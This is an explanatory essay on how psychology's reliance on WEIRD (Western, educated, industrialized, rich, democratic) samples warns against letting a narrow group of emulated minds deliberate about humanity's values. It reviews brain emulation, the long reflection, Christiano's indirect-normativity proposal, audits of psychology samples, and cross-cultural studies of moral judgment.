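# WEIRD sampling in behavioral science as a warning for choosing whose minds deliberate about humanity's values

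## The proposal to let emulated people deliberate, and the warning from psychology

For decades, psychologists drew conclusions about people in general from experiments on people in a few rich Western countries, and many of those conclusions did not hold when researchers tested them elsewhere. Some writers on the long-term future have proposed that digital copies of human minds could work out what humanity ought to value. If the first people copied came from a similarly narrow group, their answers could repeat the mistake, and much more would depend on those answers.

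Here, a deliberator is a person whose reflection is supposed to settle such a question, and a panel is the whole group of deliberators. The proposals differ in how large the panel is, how long it thinks and what happens to its conclusions.

### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's mind from a detailed scan of their brain. Nobody has made one of a human being.

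Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can copy the diarist's style and stated opinions, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary will most likely be made up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference is important for moral reflection because a deliberator would spend most of the time on questions that the original person never wrote or thought about.

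To emulate a person with present methods, researchers would first record the activity of the living brain, ideally neuron by neuron. After death they would fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers thick, image every section and trace the neurons and their connections. Then they would build a computer model with that wiring and tune it until its activity matched the recordings. The scan destroys the brain, which would presumably deter many volunteers.

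Emulating humans is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections measures about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a complete human brain would fill at least two zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They also leave aside whether an emulation would preserve its original's personality, and a panel of emulations that didn't would be of little use.

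Brain mapping is further along in insects. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" ("uploading" is the informal word for emulating a brain).

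Emulation appeals to people who want humanity to think for a long time because emulated people could think quickly. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025), a proposal to build safe AI around emulated humans, starts from the idea that one could scan a brain and run the copy faster than the original. A copy running 100 times as fast as a brain would get through five centuries of reflection in five years, and one running 10,000 times as fast would get through a million years in a century.

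Those speeds are assumptions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain even in real time strains today's computers, mostly because they lack enough memory and fast enough links between processors. Wyeth acknowledges that an emulation could go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than its surroundings, and expects any emulation to drift from its original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent it.

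### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices, such as how to use the resources of other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are its best-known advocates. It is part of a three-stage plan in which humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then reflects, and only then tries to realize its potential.

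Estimates of how long the thinking should take vary enormously. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists figures of centuries or more from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a research agenda by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill.

The long reflection doesn't require emulations, since billions of living people and their descendants could do the reflecting at the ordinary pace. In the passage of Ord's book *The Precipice* that introduces the term, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, humanity at large will "reflect upon what we truly desire". Using fast emulations instead would shorten the wait, but it would also narrow that "we" to the people on the panel.

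The main criticism of the long reflection makes a fast panel look more tempting. Critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, object that humanity could hardly remove nearly all existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and enhancing human minds. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions. If the critics are right, some of the reflection has to happen early, when the technology is new and the fewest people could have been scanned.

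### Christiano's proposal: a panel of one

The smallest possible panel appears in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wanted to give an AI a precise goal without writing down what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The designer specifies a procedure for finding the right values and tells the AI to follow whatever the procedure would produce.

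In outline, the construction has three parts:

- *H* is a mathematical model of one human being. The designers record a large amount of data from a person, such as brain imaging, and define *H* as the model that a search for the best explanation of those data would find.
- *T* is an imaginary environment in which *H* has unlimited computing power and an enormous amount of time to think.
- *U* is the number that the whole computation finally puts out. The AI's goal is to act so that *U* is as high as possible.

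The modelled person in effect grades the AI, after as much thought as the grading needs. Nobody could run this computation, but the AI only has to reason about what the result would probably be, just as a person can work out the last digit of an enormous product without multiplying it out. Even a weak AI might infer that *U* would be low if it tortured people.

The panel could grow beyond one person. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the online discussion of the idea, Christiano expected that the person would soon make a pleasant place to work and then a community of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. But the first person would choose the others. One participant thought the task "far too hard for one person", who would have to organize a productive society of emulations while keeping everyone's values, including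 their own, from drifting. Another pointed out that small early decisions about the surroundings could change all the later ones. A third worried about how intelligent the person had to be, and remarked that a village fool would fail. A more intelligent person may get further in the reasoning, but their moral starting points would not be more typical as a result.

Christiano did not consider the design an adequate solution. He offered it as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He later moved to a version that relies on people living in the real world, partly because hypothetical people in such strange circumstances might reach different conclusions from ours. The original design serves here as a limiting case, in which everything depends on whose brain supplied the data.

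Porter (2012), in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, rejected this approach. He saw "zero practical value" in handing the hard questions to simulated humans, and expected nonhuman AI to arrive before anyone could emulate a brain. He wanted scientists to work out how humans actually make decisions, and then idealize that process by its own standards. This would avoid emulation, but someone would still have to choose which humans to study.

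### WEIRD people and biased samples

Psychologists have made that decision many times, mostly without noticing. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called the people psychologists usually study WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They argued that WEIRD people are often unusual by world standards and so poorly represent everyone else. Journal audits have since confirmed how heavily the field relies on WEIRD subjects. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion is strongest in WEIRD societies, and researchers found no illusion at all among some foragers, though textbooks had presented it as a fact about human vision.

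The WEIRD label was a reminder to researchers, not a scientific category or one end of a scale on which all other societies fall. Two societies outside the label can differ from each other as much as either differs from the United States.

The underlying mistake is common in statistics. Suppose a librarian wants to know whether the adults of a town would like the library to open in the evening, and asks everyone who comes in on a Tuesday morning. The town's adults are the *target population*, the people the librarian wants to draw a conclusion about. The Tuesday visitors are the *sample*. Suppose also that 2,000 of the town's 10,000 adults are free on weekday mornings, and 10 percent of them want evening hours. The other 8,000 are at work, and 60 percent of them want evening hours. Then 5,000 adults, half the total, want evening hours, but the librarian will estimate about 10 percent.

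This is *selection bias*, the error that arises when the chance of being in a sample is related to the thing being measured. Asking on twenty Tuesdays would give a steadier figure, but it would still be about 10 percent. If the two groups had wanted evening hours equally often, the same lopsided sample would have given the right answer. So a narrow sample counts against a conclusion only if the narrowness is related to the answer.

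For a panel of emulations, the target population is all of humanity, and the panel is meant to measure what people would come to value after long reflection. Using a single person, as in Christiano's proposal, adds a separate problem. A fair lottery among the more than eight billion people alive would remove the selection bias, but it could still pick someone with very uncommon views.

### The argument in four premises

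The warning can now be put as an argument:

1. The people who can be scanned early will be a narrow group.
2. That group's moral intuitions differ from those of the rest of humanity. (A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right or wrong, made without conscious derivation from a principle.)
3. The differences survive deliberation.
4. The conclusions will be treated as humanity's own.

No published source contains the whole argument. The point about narrow samples comes from Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, and the hope that reflection will settle humanity's values comes from Ord and MacAskill. The closest to a complete version is a 2025 reply to Wyeth, in which the writer Wei Dai objected that hand-picked first emulations would not be "representative of humanity".

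The argument needs all four premises. If early scanning reached a fair cross-section of the world, or if people everywhere shared the same intuitions, the panel's intuitions would be representative. If long deliberation led everyone to the same conclusions, their starting points would hardly matter. And if people took the panel's conclusions as only the opinion of a few dozen emulations, the panel would not be misrepresenting anyone. Each premise can also be true to a degree, so the size of the effect matters as well as its existence.

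Evidence about who would be scanned early can only be indirect. Cost, location, law and health would all limit who could be scanned, and records of who obtained earlier technologies show how such limits have worked before. Psychology's samples are a second source of evidence, because there too, who took part depended largely on convenience. Language models are a third, because their makers built them from the human writing that was easiest to collect.

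Whether moral intuitions differ is the best-studied part. Researchers have presented the same moral cases to people in many societies, run value surveys in most of the world's countries, and searched ethnographic records for rules that appear everywhere. They can then use statistical theory to estimate, from a measured difference between groups, how far a skewed panel would move a result. But all these studies measure the opinions of living people who have had only minutes to think.

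It is still far from clear whether the differences would survive deliberation. Experiments on deliberation follow people for hours or days, far short of a century of reflection. Philosophers have argued about whether reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they cohere, would bring people with different starting points together. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of a later design in the same family as Christiano's, argued that people's basic norms leave their moral views very much undetermined, and that their surroundings, especially the competition for status, determine much of what remains. If so, deliberators from different cultures might grow alike after long enough in one virtual environment. They might equally adopt whatever views that environment rewarded, and its designers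 would probably come from the same narrow group.

No experiment can establish how people will treat the panel's conclusions, because that depends on the panel's purpose, which differs between proposals. Christiano's design would have a powerful AI act on one person's verdict, with consequences for everybody. Wyeth does not believe that "human values" exist, and wants each emulation to serve the person it came from. The charge of bad sampling does not apply to an emulation that claims to speak for one person, because its target population is one, but it does apply once somebody uses a few people's conclusions to decide for the rest. Whether that would be wrong, or only unrepresentative, is a question for moral and political philosophy.

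## Audits of whom psychology studied, and what attempts to widen the samples achieved

Psychologists have repeatedly audited who takes part in their experiments. Some audits include studies from as early as 1949 and others run to 2023, so they cover years before and after the criticism of narrow samples became widely known.

### Arnett's count and the argument built on it

In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett published a count of the samples in six journals of the American Psychological Association, each the leading journal in its branch of psychology. From 2003 to 2007, 68 percent of the subjects came from the United States, and 96 percent came from Western industrialized countries, which held 12 percent of the world's people. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples and 80 percent of the samples from other countries consisted only of undergraduates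 taking psychology courses.

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) began their case in *The Weirdest People in the World?* with this count. They used it to show that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be a research subject as a random person from outside the West, a comparison later writers often repeated. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If 67 percent of the American samples were students, then about 46 percent of all samples were drawn from some 15 million American undergraduates, while the 4 percent from outside the West were drawn from about 5.7 billion people. Per person, that makes the students about 4,300 times as likely to be studied.

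If Henrich and colleagues calculated it this way, the figure is too high for psychology as a whole, because it applies the student share of one social psychology journal to all six. A cruder comparison avoids that problem by leaving students out. Since 96 percent of samples came from 12 percent of humanity, a randomly chosen Westerner was still about 175 times as likely to take part as someone from elsewhere.

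None of this proves the findings were wrong. Henrich and colleagues named two conditions under which a researcher could reasonably generalize from a narrow sample. The first is good evidence that people vary little in the respect under study. An anatomist counting the chambers of the human heart needs only a few hearts, and they can all come from the same place. The second is that the sample lies near the middle of the human range, so that its average is close to the average for all people. A panel of deliberators from near the middle would give roughly the right average but leave out the people at both ends, and a group that is typical on one moral question may be extreme on another.

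Henrich and colleagues then reviewed experiments that compared populations, and concluded that psychology often met neither condition. Results varied a good deal in areas from visual perception to moral reasoning, and WEIRD subjects were frequently at one end of the range. The review compared industrialized with small-scale societies, Western with other industrialized societies, Americans with other Westerners, and American students with other Americans. The evidence was uneven, since they found few experiments in which Americans and other Westerners had done the same tasks, and relied partly on national statistics such as divorce rates and working hours. They expected that a complete list of the things all humans share would be long, but complained that psychologists could not tell which of their findings belonged on it.

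### Why the samples were narrow

Students are cheap to recruit and always nearby, and many take part for course credit. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, compare them to the mice and worms that biologists rely on. Before the 1950s, social psychologists did more of their work in factories and military training centers. As laboratory experiments took over, the share of studies in one leading journal that used college students rose from 20 percent in 1949 to 49 percent in 1959. Across four leading journals, the share was 61 percent in 1969 and 70 percent in 1979.

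Psychologists knew their samples were narrow. As early as 1946, one complained that the science of human behavior was largely "the science of the behavior of sophomores" (second-year students).

Researchers also tend to study people in their own countries. In Arnett's count, 73 percent of first authors worked at American universities and 99 percent at Western ones. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* (2025), an audit of management research, found a similar pattern in that field. Authors in less WEIRD countries often sampled people at home, so a journal with more varied authors would probably get more varied samples. Such authors were rare, however. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East have about 29 percent of the world's people but supplied half a percent of the authors in the main group of journals.

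These practical reasons rested on an assumption that studying any normal mind would be enough. In Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig, one of the first in experimental psychology, researchers took turns as each other's subjects and accepted a single person as sufficient evidence. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that psychologists have since changed most of their methods but kept this idea. Few authors defended it openly. According to Henrich and colleagues, a typical article gave the participants' age and gender, described its finding as a fact about how people think, and did not discuss who else it might apply to. Arnett observed that psychologists would bristle if a journal's title named the people its authors had actually studied.

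A team looking for its first volunteers to scan would face similar temptations. The nearest willing people would be colleagues, students and supporters of the project, and the team could easily think of them as typical human beings.

### Later counts

Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, coded 3,447 articles published in the same six journals from 2014 to 2018. The American share of samples had fallen from 68 to 62 percent, while the share from other English-speaking countries stayed at 14 percent and the share from the rest of Europe rose from 13 to 17 percent. The "majority world", meaning Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most people live, supplied 4 to 5 percent.

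Even the small fall in the American share depends on the method of counting. Like Arnett, Thalmayer and colleagues counted each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one Brazilian study counts as half Brazilian. They also counted every sample separately. *Research priorities concerning formal and informal learning in low- and middle-income countries* (Robinson, 2024) lists their audit at 67 percent American and 96 percent WEIRD, probably from this second count. Arnett used only the first method, so comparing his figures directly with these would be unfair. But the gap between the audit's two counts suggests that many foreign samples were additions to mainly American work.

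Newer audits cover other journals. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, examined *Psychological Science*, a leading general journal, for the first three months of 2023. Six of 69 samples (9 percent) came from outside the West, compared with 10 percent in both 2014 and 2017. These numbers are too small to reveal a slight trend, but a large improvement would have been visible.

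British journals draw less on a single country. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples from five British Psychological Society journals covering general, social, clinical, developmental and health psychology. The United Kingdom supplied 20 percent of the samples, the United States 17.7 percent, and Western countries as a whole 67.6 percent. For another 13.1 percent, researchers had not reported where participants lived. Petrutiu and colleagues suspect that many of these participants were also Western, since writers tend to leave out what they consider normal. That would bring the Western share to about 80 percent.

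| Audit | Journals | Years | American samples | Samples from outside the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnett's original count | Six American journals | 2003–2007 | 68% | 4% |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | The same six | 2014–2018 | 62% | 4–5% |
| Awad | *Psychological Science* | Early 2023 | Not given | 9% |
| Petrutiu and colleagues | Five British journals | 2021–2023 | 17.7% | 18.6%, with 13.1% unknown |

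The British figure looks better partly because Petrutiu and colleagues classed Eastern Europe as non-Western, while the auditors of the American journals treated Europe as one region. Without Eastern Europe, the British figure is 14.2 percent. Only 15 of the 1,293 samples came from Africa.

All these audits cover leading English-language journals, so their counts omit work published in other languages. In many countries, psychologists concentrate on local issues and publish in languages other than English, according to *To Whom National Culture Matters* (2026), a study of country names in titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2020.

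### Remedies

Recruiting online was the easiest remedy, and it spread fastest. In 2005, Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks online for small payments. From 2014 to 2018, 35 percent of the studies in the leading American social psychology journal recruited participants only through it. In the British social psychology journal, 59 percent of samples came from such platforms and 19 percent consisted of students. An earlier analysis of the same journal's articles on prejudice from 1990 to 2005 found that 77 percent of studies used only students.

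Students had largely disappeared from the samples, but the people who replaced them did not represent humanity either. Mechanical Turk workers live mostly in the United States and India, and they are younger, better educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs warn that psychologists may have replaced one narrow pool of participants with another.

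Other online methods reach further. One team used Facebook to advertise a questionnaire about friends and romantic partners, offered feedback on people's relationships as a reward, and got 18,707 participants in 46 countries. Awad's own website on the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars attracted more than ten million people. Participants still need an internet connection and an interest in the subject. Survey companies can supply samples that match a country's population by age and gender, but they may be unbalanced in income or religiosity.

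Awad also points out that highly educated people outside the West give answers similar to those of Westerners. In countries where English is a second language, an online questionnaire in English will reach mostly those people, so a sample can include many countries and still underrepresent people who answer differently from Westerners. A panel with one emulated person from every nation could have the same fault if all of them were university graduates.

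Projects that unite many laboratories give researchers more control over whom they reach. In the Psychological Science Accelerator and in ManyBabies, which studies infants, teams in different countries work on the same question, and each team knows its own country. Awad lists several weaknesses: many collaborators trained in the West, some only collect data for a design that others chose, and sites have used different procedures. When one country uses interviews and another uses online forms, for example, it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from culture or method.

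The easiest remedy is for researchers to keep the same samples but state how far they expect their results to generalize. Mostafa Salari Rad and colleagues recommended in 2018 that authors report their participants' age, class, ethnicity, religion and nationality, name the sampled population when they state a finding, and discuss whether the finding would hold elsewhere. They also proposed that journals award badges for diverse samples and set a target of non-WEIRD samples in at least half of all papers.

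Of the studies published in *Psychological Science* in 2014, 84 percent did not suggest testing the phenomenon in another culture. Reporting was still incomplete in the British journals several years later. Authors gave their participants' gender for 95 percent of samples, education for 53 percent, race for 37 percent and social class for 27 percent.

Such statements would be useful for a panel of emulations. If the panel's verdict came with a description of the people who reached it, it would be harder to mistake for humanity's verdict. But the description helps only if somebody reads it before acting on the verdict, and under Christiano's design a powerful AI would just pursue the result.

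### Why awareness changed so little

Almost every psychologist must have heard the criticism. Petrutiu and colleagues counted more than 17,000 citations of Henrich and colleagues' article, and Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs say the article has had a huge effect on how psychologists talk.

Its timing was bad, because from 2011 psychologists were busy with another crisis. Many published results did not replicate. In the best-known test, researchers repeated 100 experiments. Of the originals, 97 had given statistically significant results, but only 36 of the repetitions gave a significant result in the same direction. Fixing this first seemed sensible, since an effect that doesn't replicate among students in the same town is hardly worth testing in Kenya. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs disagree with that order because they think psychology's WEIRDness helped cause its other troubles.

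Psychologists can change their habits, as they did in response to the replication crisis. Journals began to reward authors who registered their hypotheses in advance and shared their data. Böschen (2023), in *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, used software to extract information from 57,909 articles in 12 journals and estimated that the median sample grew from 105 people in 2010–2015 to 190 afterwards. Larger samples from the same places reduce chance error but not selection bias.

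A psychologist can recruit another hundred people online in an afternoon. Working in an unfamiliar country takes translators, local partners, ethical approval and money, and the resulting article helps a career about as much. Thalmayer and colleagues had expected only modest change because researchers are under pressure to publish quickly and local samples are far easier to get.

Researchers in poorer countries could do the work themselves, but they face obstacles too. Robinson mentions electricity for only a few hours a day, restricted internet access, and universities that cannot afford journals or data-analysis software. She edited a collection of articles on learning that required at least one author from a low- or middle-income country, and offered extra rounds of revision to those who needed them. Nine of the 14 accepted articles had only authors from such countries. The process took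 so long that all her co-editors had to step down before it ended. The publication fee for one article was more than a quarter of its first author's annual income, and a grant had to cover most of the fees.

Editors decide what counts as interesting, and they are less varied than authors. Across 68 psychology journals in Robinson's comparison, 60 percent of editors worked in the United States, compared with 44 percent of authors. Arnett asked in 2008 for more editors from other countries, but Wong and Cowden (2022), in *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases*, note that the editorial boards of the American journals had hardly changed ten years later.

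Knowing about the bias did little by itself. Most of the changes that followed were ones that individual researchers could make cheaply or that journals rewarded. People setting up a panel might want a fair sample of humanity and still begin with whoever was available, unless someone had funded wider recruitment in advance.

### Who chooses the questions

Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that psychology would remain WEIRD even with "total sampling", in which psychologists test every person alive, because researchers with a Western education would still have chosen the theories and the tasks. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs name two common assumptions. One is individualism, which they define as the idea that processes inside a single person explain behavior. The other is universalism, the idea that psychology's findings should hold for all humans.

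Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs find the methods narrow too. Much experimental work resembles a school test, in which the researcher sets a problem and the participant solves it. Anthropologists more often watch people deal with problems of their own choosing. The universities, journals and funding bodies that support this research are also Western, which the two consider in some ways the most basic difficulty.

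Wong and Cowden give an example of how a questionnaire can exclude an answer. In psychology, "locus of control" means people's beliefs about whether what happens to them depends on themselves or on outside forces. If a questionnaire puts these beliefs at opposite ends of one scale, students have to choose between them. Chinese students may hold both strongly, crediting their success to their own ability and effort and also to their parents, good teachers and luck. Testing more Chinese students would not reveal this unless researchers also replaced the single scale with two.

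A perfectly representative panel could have the same trouble, because somebody has to write its first agenda. If the first question is how to share out happiness among individuals, there is little room for a deliberator who thinks morality begins with duties to family, ancestors or God. Setting out to find one set of values for everybody rules out the view that different communities may rightly live by different values. The long reflection is already somewhat universalist in this way, since its purpose is to find out what humanity as a whole should value.

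Deliberators would have more freedom than participants in an experiment. With centuries ahead of them, they could spend their first ten years rewriting the agenda, and might well do so. They would have less influence over how their answer is used, because in Christiano's construction the final output is a single number that an AI maximizes. Even a deliberator who came to think maximizing was the wrong approach would have to express that as a score.

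Psychologists disagree about whether the people who set research questions must themselves come from many cultures. Salari Rad and colleagues argued that a diverse science needs diverse scientists. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on WEIRD, most researchers agree that more colleagues from other societies would help, but some think that people of any background can learn to ask better questions by studying ethnography and the history of other places. For a panel deliberating about humanity's values, such study would be easier to arrange than a diverse membership, but it would leave people from WEIRD societies to decide when they had learned enough.

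### Dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD

Once the over-studied group had a name, it was tempting to treat everyone else as a group too. The encyclopedia entry compares this mistake to discovering penguins and then classing all other animals as "non-penguins", which puts cobras together with robins and ticks. The term's originators had warned against using it as a category or a scale, but researchers have still argued over which countries qualify, and some have built an index of WEIRDness with a score for each letter.

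An editor could meet the target that Salari Rad and colleagues proposed for journals by filling the non-WEIRD half entirely with samples of university students in Beijing. Similarly, a panel with half its members from outside the West could lack anyone from Africa, or anyone who had never been to school. Researchers choosing where to run a study can now use measures of cultural distance, which quantify how far apart two populations' survey answers are, instead of just classifying populations as WEIRD or not.

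### Objections to the demand for diverse samples

When Arnett called for representative samples, some psychologists rejected the goal. They held that a science advances by testing theories, and that cultural differences are useful when they help to test one. Arnett (2009), in *The neglected 95%, a challenge to psychology's philosophy of science*, replied to two supporting and two opposing comments, and attributed the disagreement to the philosophy of science that dominates American psychology. The critics have a point about experiments. A researcher who wants to show that sleep loss can impair memory needs two comparable groups, and both may consist of students. But a panel is supposed to estimate what humanity would conclude, and that estimate depends on who is in the sample.

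The psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that concern about WEIRD samples has gone too far in research on basic mental processes. His main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Henrich and colleagues had used to show that even vision varies between societies. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among right-angled buildings learn to read the arrowheads on the lines as corners. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone have since called this account "almost certainly false". The illusion also works with curved lines and by touch, and people born blind experience it as soon as they gain sight. Guppies trained to swim toward the longer of two lines made the same mistake as humans.

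This evidence counts strongly against the idea that buildings create the illusion. It does not show that the illusion is equally strong everywhere, because guppies and humans could share a tendency that experience then strengthens or weakens. But Amir and Firestone also found serious faults in the 1960s fieldwork behind the claim that its strength varies, so the example is now weak evidence of variation. Inzlicht adds that when researchers repeated 12 tasks meant to distinguish Eastern from Western thinking, half showed no cultural difference, and some showed the opposite of the original claim. He concludes that WEIRD samples may be perfectly adequate for many questions about attention, memory and perception, and that the money for widening samples would do more good elsewhere.

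He does not extend this to ethics. He expects culture to matter most for social norms, values, ideas of the self and moral intuitions, which are what a panel would spend its time on. But the failed replications are a reason to be careful there too. A striking difference between two small groups on one task may not replicate, so the premise that moral intuitions differ needs support from large studies that put the same moral cases to people in many societies.

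## Experiments comparing moral judgments across societies

Researchers have compared moral judgments across societies by scoring how people reason about a dilemma and by comparing their verdicts on the same story. They have found differences with both methods, but it is harder to tell whether people differed in their values or in how they understood the question.

### Stages of moral reasoning

For decades, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development was the most influential. He proposed that people pass through up to three levels as they grow up. At the preconventional level, children judge an act by its physical results, such as pain or pleasure. At the conventional level, people judge by external standards, especially those that keep their group in order. Some then reach a postconventional level, where they judge by abstract principles of justice and individual rights.

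Henrich and colleagues reviewed how well this scheme fits people outside the West. The main evidence was John Snarey's 1985 analysis of studies from 27 countries. He found postconventional reasoning in every sample from Western cities, but none in small-scale societies, which live mainly by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Lack of schooling doesn't fully explain the difference, because faculty members at Kuwait University also scored lower than typical Western adults. Older faculty members there scored no higher than younger ones, although scores rise with age in the West.

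Kohlberg's scheme implies that these professors had stopped developing early. But the highest level also describes a particular moral tradition, one that Henrich and colleagues recognize in most Western constitutions. A person who reflected for decades and concluded that duties to family come before individual rights would probably get a low score. The test can't distinguish people who have thought less from people who have reached a different conclusion. If a panel's organizers used it to find the most advanced moral reasoners, they would choose mostly educated Westerners.

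The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues described the variety without ranking it. They distinguished three ethics:

- The *ethic of autonomy* is about justice, rights and harm to individuals.
- The *ethic of community* is about the duties that come with a person's role in a family or society.
- The *ethic of divinity* treats people as bearers of something holy, which they must not degrade. Choices about food, sex or hygiene can then be wrong even if they hurt nobody else.

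Henrich and colleagues concluded that well-off, secular Westerners are unusual in basing their moral judgments almost entirely on autonomy. Religious conservatives in the West draw on a wider range of moral concerns, so a panel could gain some moral variety without recruiting abroad. Researchers have since used questionnaires on "moral foundations" to measure this range in many countries.

Concern for personal freedom also exists outside the West. In *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked junior high school students about conflicts between a personal choice and a moral demand. By ninth grade, both urban and rural students tended to defend the personal choice. Ye and colleagues tested a theory, developed outside China, that adolescents seem to go backward morally for a time, and found that it fit Chinese students to some degree.

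### Intentions and accidents

Researchers who compare people's verdicts on particular acts don't have to grade anyone's reasoning. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* to test the well-supported claim that people everywhere take a wrongdoer's reasons into account. Nearly all the earlier evidence for this claim came from WEIRD societies, and none came from small-scale societies outside the West.

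The team, mostly anthropologists, questioned 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia and villagers who fish and garden on Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

Each participant heard four short stories, about hitting someone, stealing a bag, poisoning a village well and eating a forbidden food. The stories had matched versions. In one version of the theft, a man deliberately takes another person's bag, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Two more versions didn't state his intention but gave him either a motive, such as seeing expensive things in the bag, or a reason not to take it, such as seeing nothing of value. Participants then used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment or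 reward, and what other people would think of him.

Across all ten societies, listeners had five times the odds of rating an act one step more harshly when it was deliberate or motivated. For example, if one listener in three would choose the harsher rating for an accident, the odds are 1 to 2. Five times those odds is 5 to 2, so about 71 percent would choose it for the deliberate act.

Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no statistically significant difference overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. It may still have had some effect there, since the samples averaged only about 32 people per society, and the Himba did respond to intent in at least one of the four stories. Yasawa was the only society where the team found no effect in any story.

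The effect of intent also depended on the type of wrong. Intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft, by 7 for poisoning and by only 1.5 for forbidden food. Societies differed most in how much intent mattered for theft, followed by poisoning, the two acts that participants considered most harmful to the victim. They hardly differed on food, where one might have expected the most disagreement because earlier Western studies had also found that intentions count for less in judgments about purity.

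In a separate set of stories, the team tested five possible excuses for hitting someone. Participants everywhere accepted self-defense, and also necessity, as when a man strikes somebody who is blocking the way to a bucket he needs to put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa they even praised self-defense. Insanity and honest mistakes greatly softened judgments in these two places but not at all on Yasawa. No society excused an attacker who sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. (Here "everywhere" means nine societies, because the team did not collect these answers from the Himba.)

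Barrett and colleagues therefore rejected the strong version of the original claim, that people in all societies consider a wrongdoer's reasons in most moral judgments, especially about harm. They accepted a weak version, that reasons play some role everywhere but that this role varies with the society and the situation.

Differences also appear between and within large societies. In earlier studies that the team cites, Americans gave intentions more weight than Japanese people did, and American Christians gave them more weight than American Jews did. A panel recruited in Los Angeles would probably represent humanity well on self-defense, but its judgments of accidents would be near one end of the range, and Henrich and colleagues warned that a narrow sample is least useful there.

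### Whether people were answering the same question

The anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned the ten-society experiment in a blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016). He doubted that words such as "bad person" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in every language, as they must for researchers to compare the ratings as numbers. The Yasawans had given much the same mild answer to every story. Sperber thought a more plausible explanation was that they considered pointing to the middle of the scale the proper way to do the task.

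He also thought the stories fitted some places badly. The theft involves strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other. Other researchers had reported that Yasawans find stealing from expensive tourist resorts more acceptable than stealing from fellow villagers, so their mild view of stealing from a stranger might have little to do with intentions.

In the Ultimatum Game, an economic experiment, one player offers to share a sum of money with another, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The Lamalera of Indonesia make very generous offers, while the Tsimane of Bolivia make very low ones. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, suggested that both groups might have the same sense of fairness but different ideas about whose money it was. The Lamalera, who hunt together, may see the money as joint property, and the Tsimane,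 who garden alone, may see it as their own.

H. Clark Barrett, who led the ten-society experiment, replied to Sperber in the comments and conceded that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. He wrote that his team had set out to document differences, and that explaining them would take years more work. But he was fairly confident that the answers were moral judgments. Experienced ethnographers had helped design the stories and checked the translations by translating them back. Participants who called an act very bad also said that others would think badly of the person who did it and that he deserved punishment. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked whether Barrett was trying to have it both ways by admitting that interpretations might differ while announcing that moral judgments differed.

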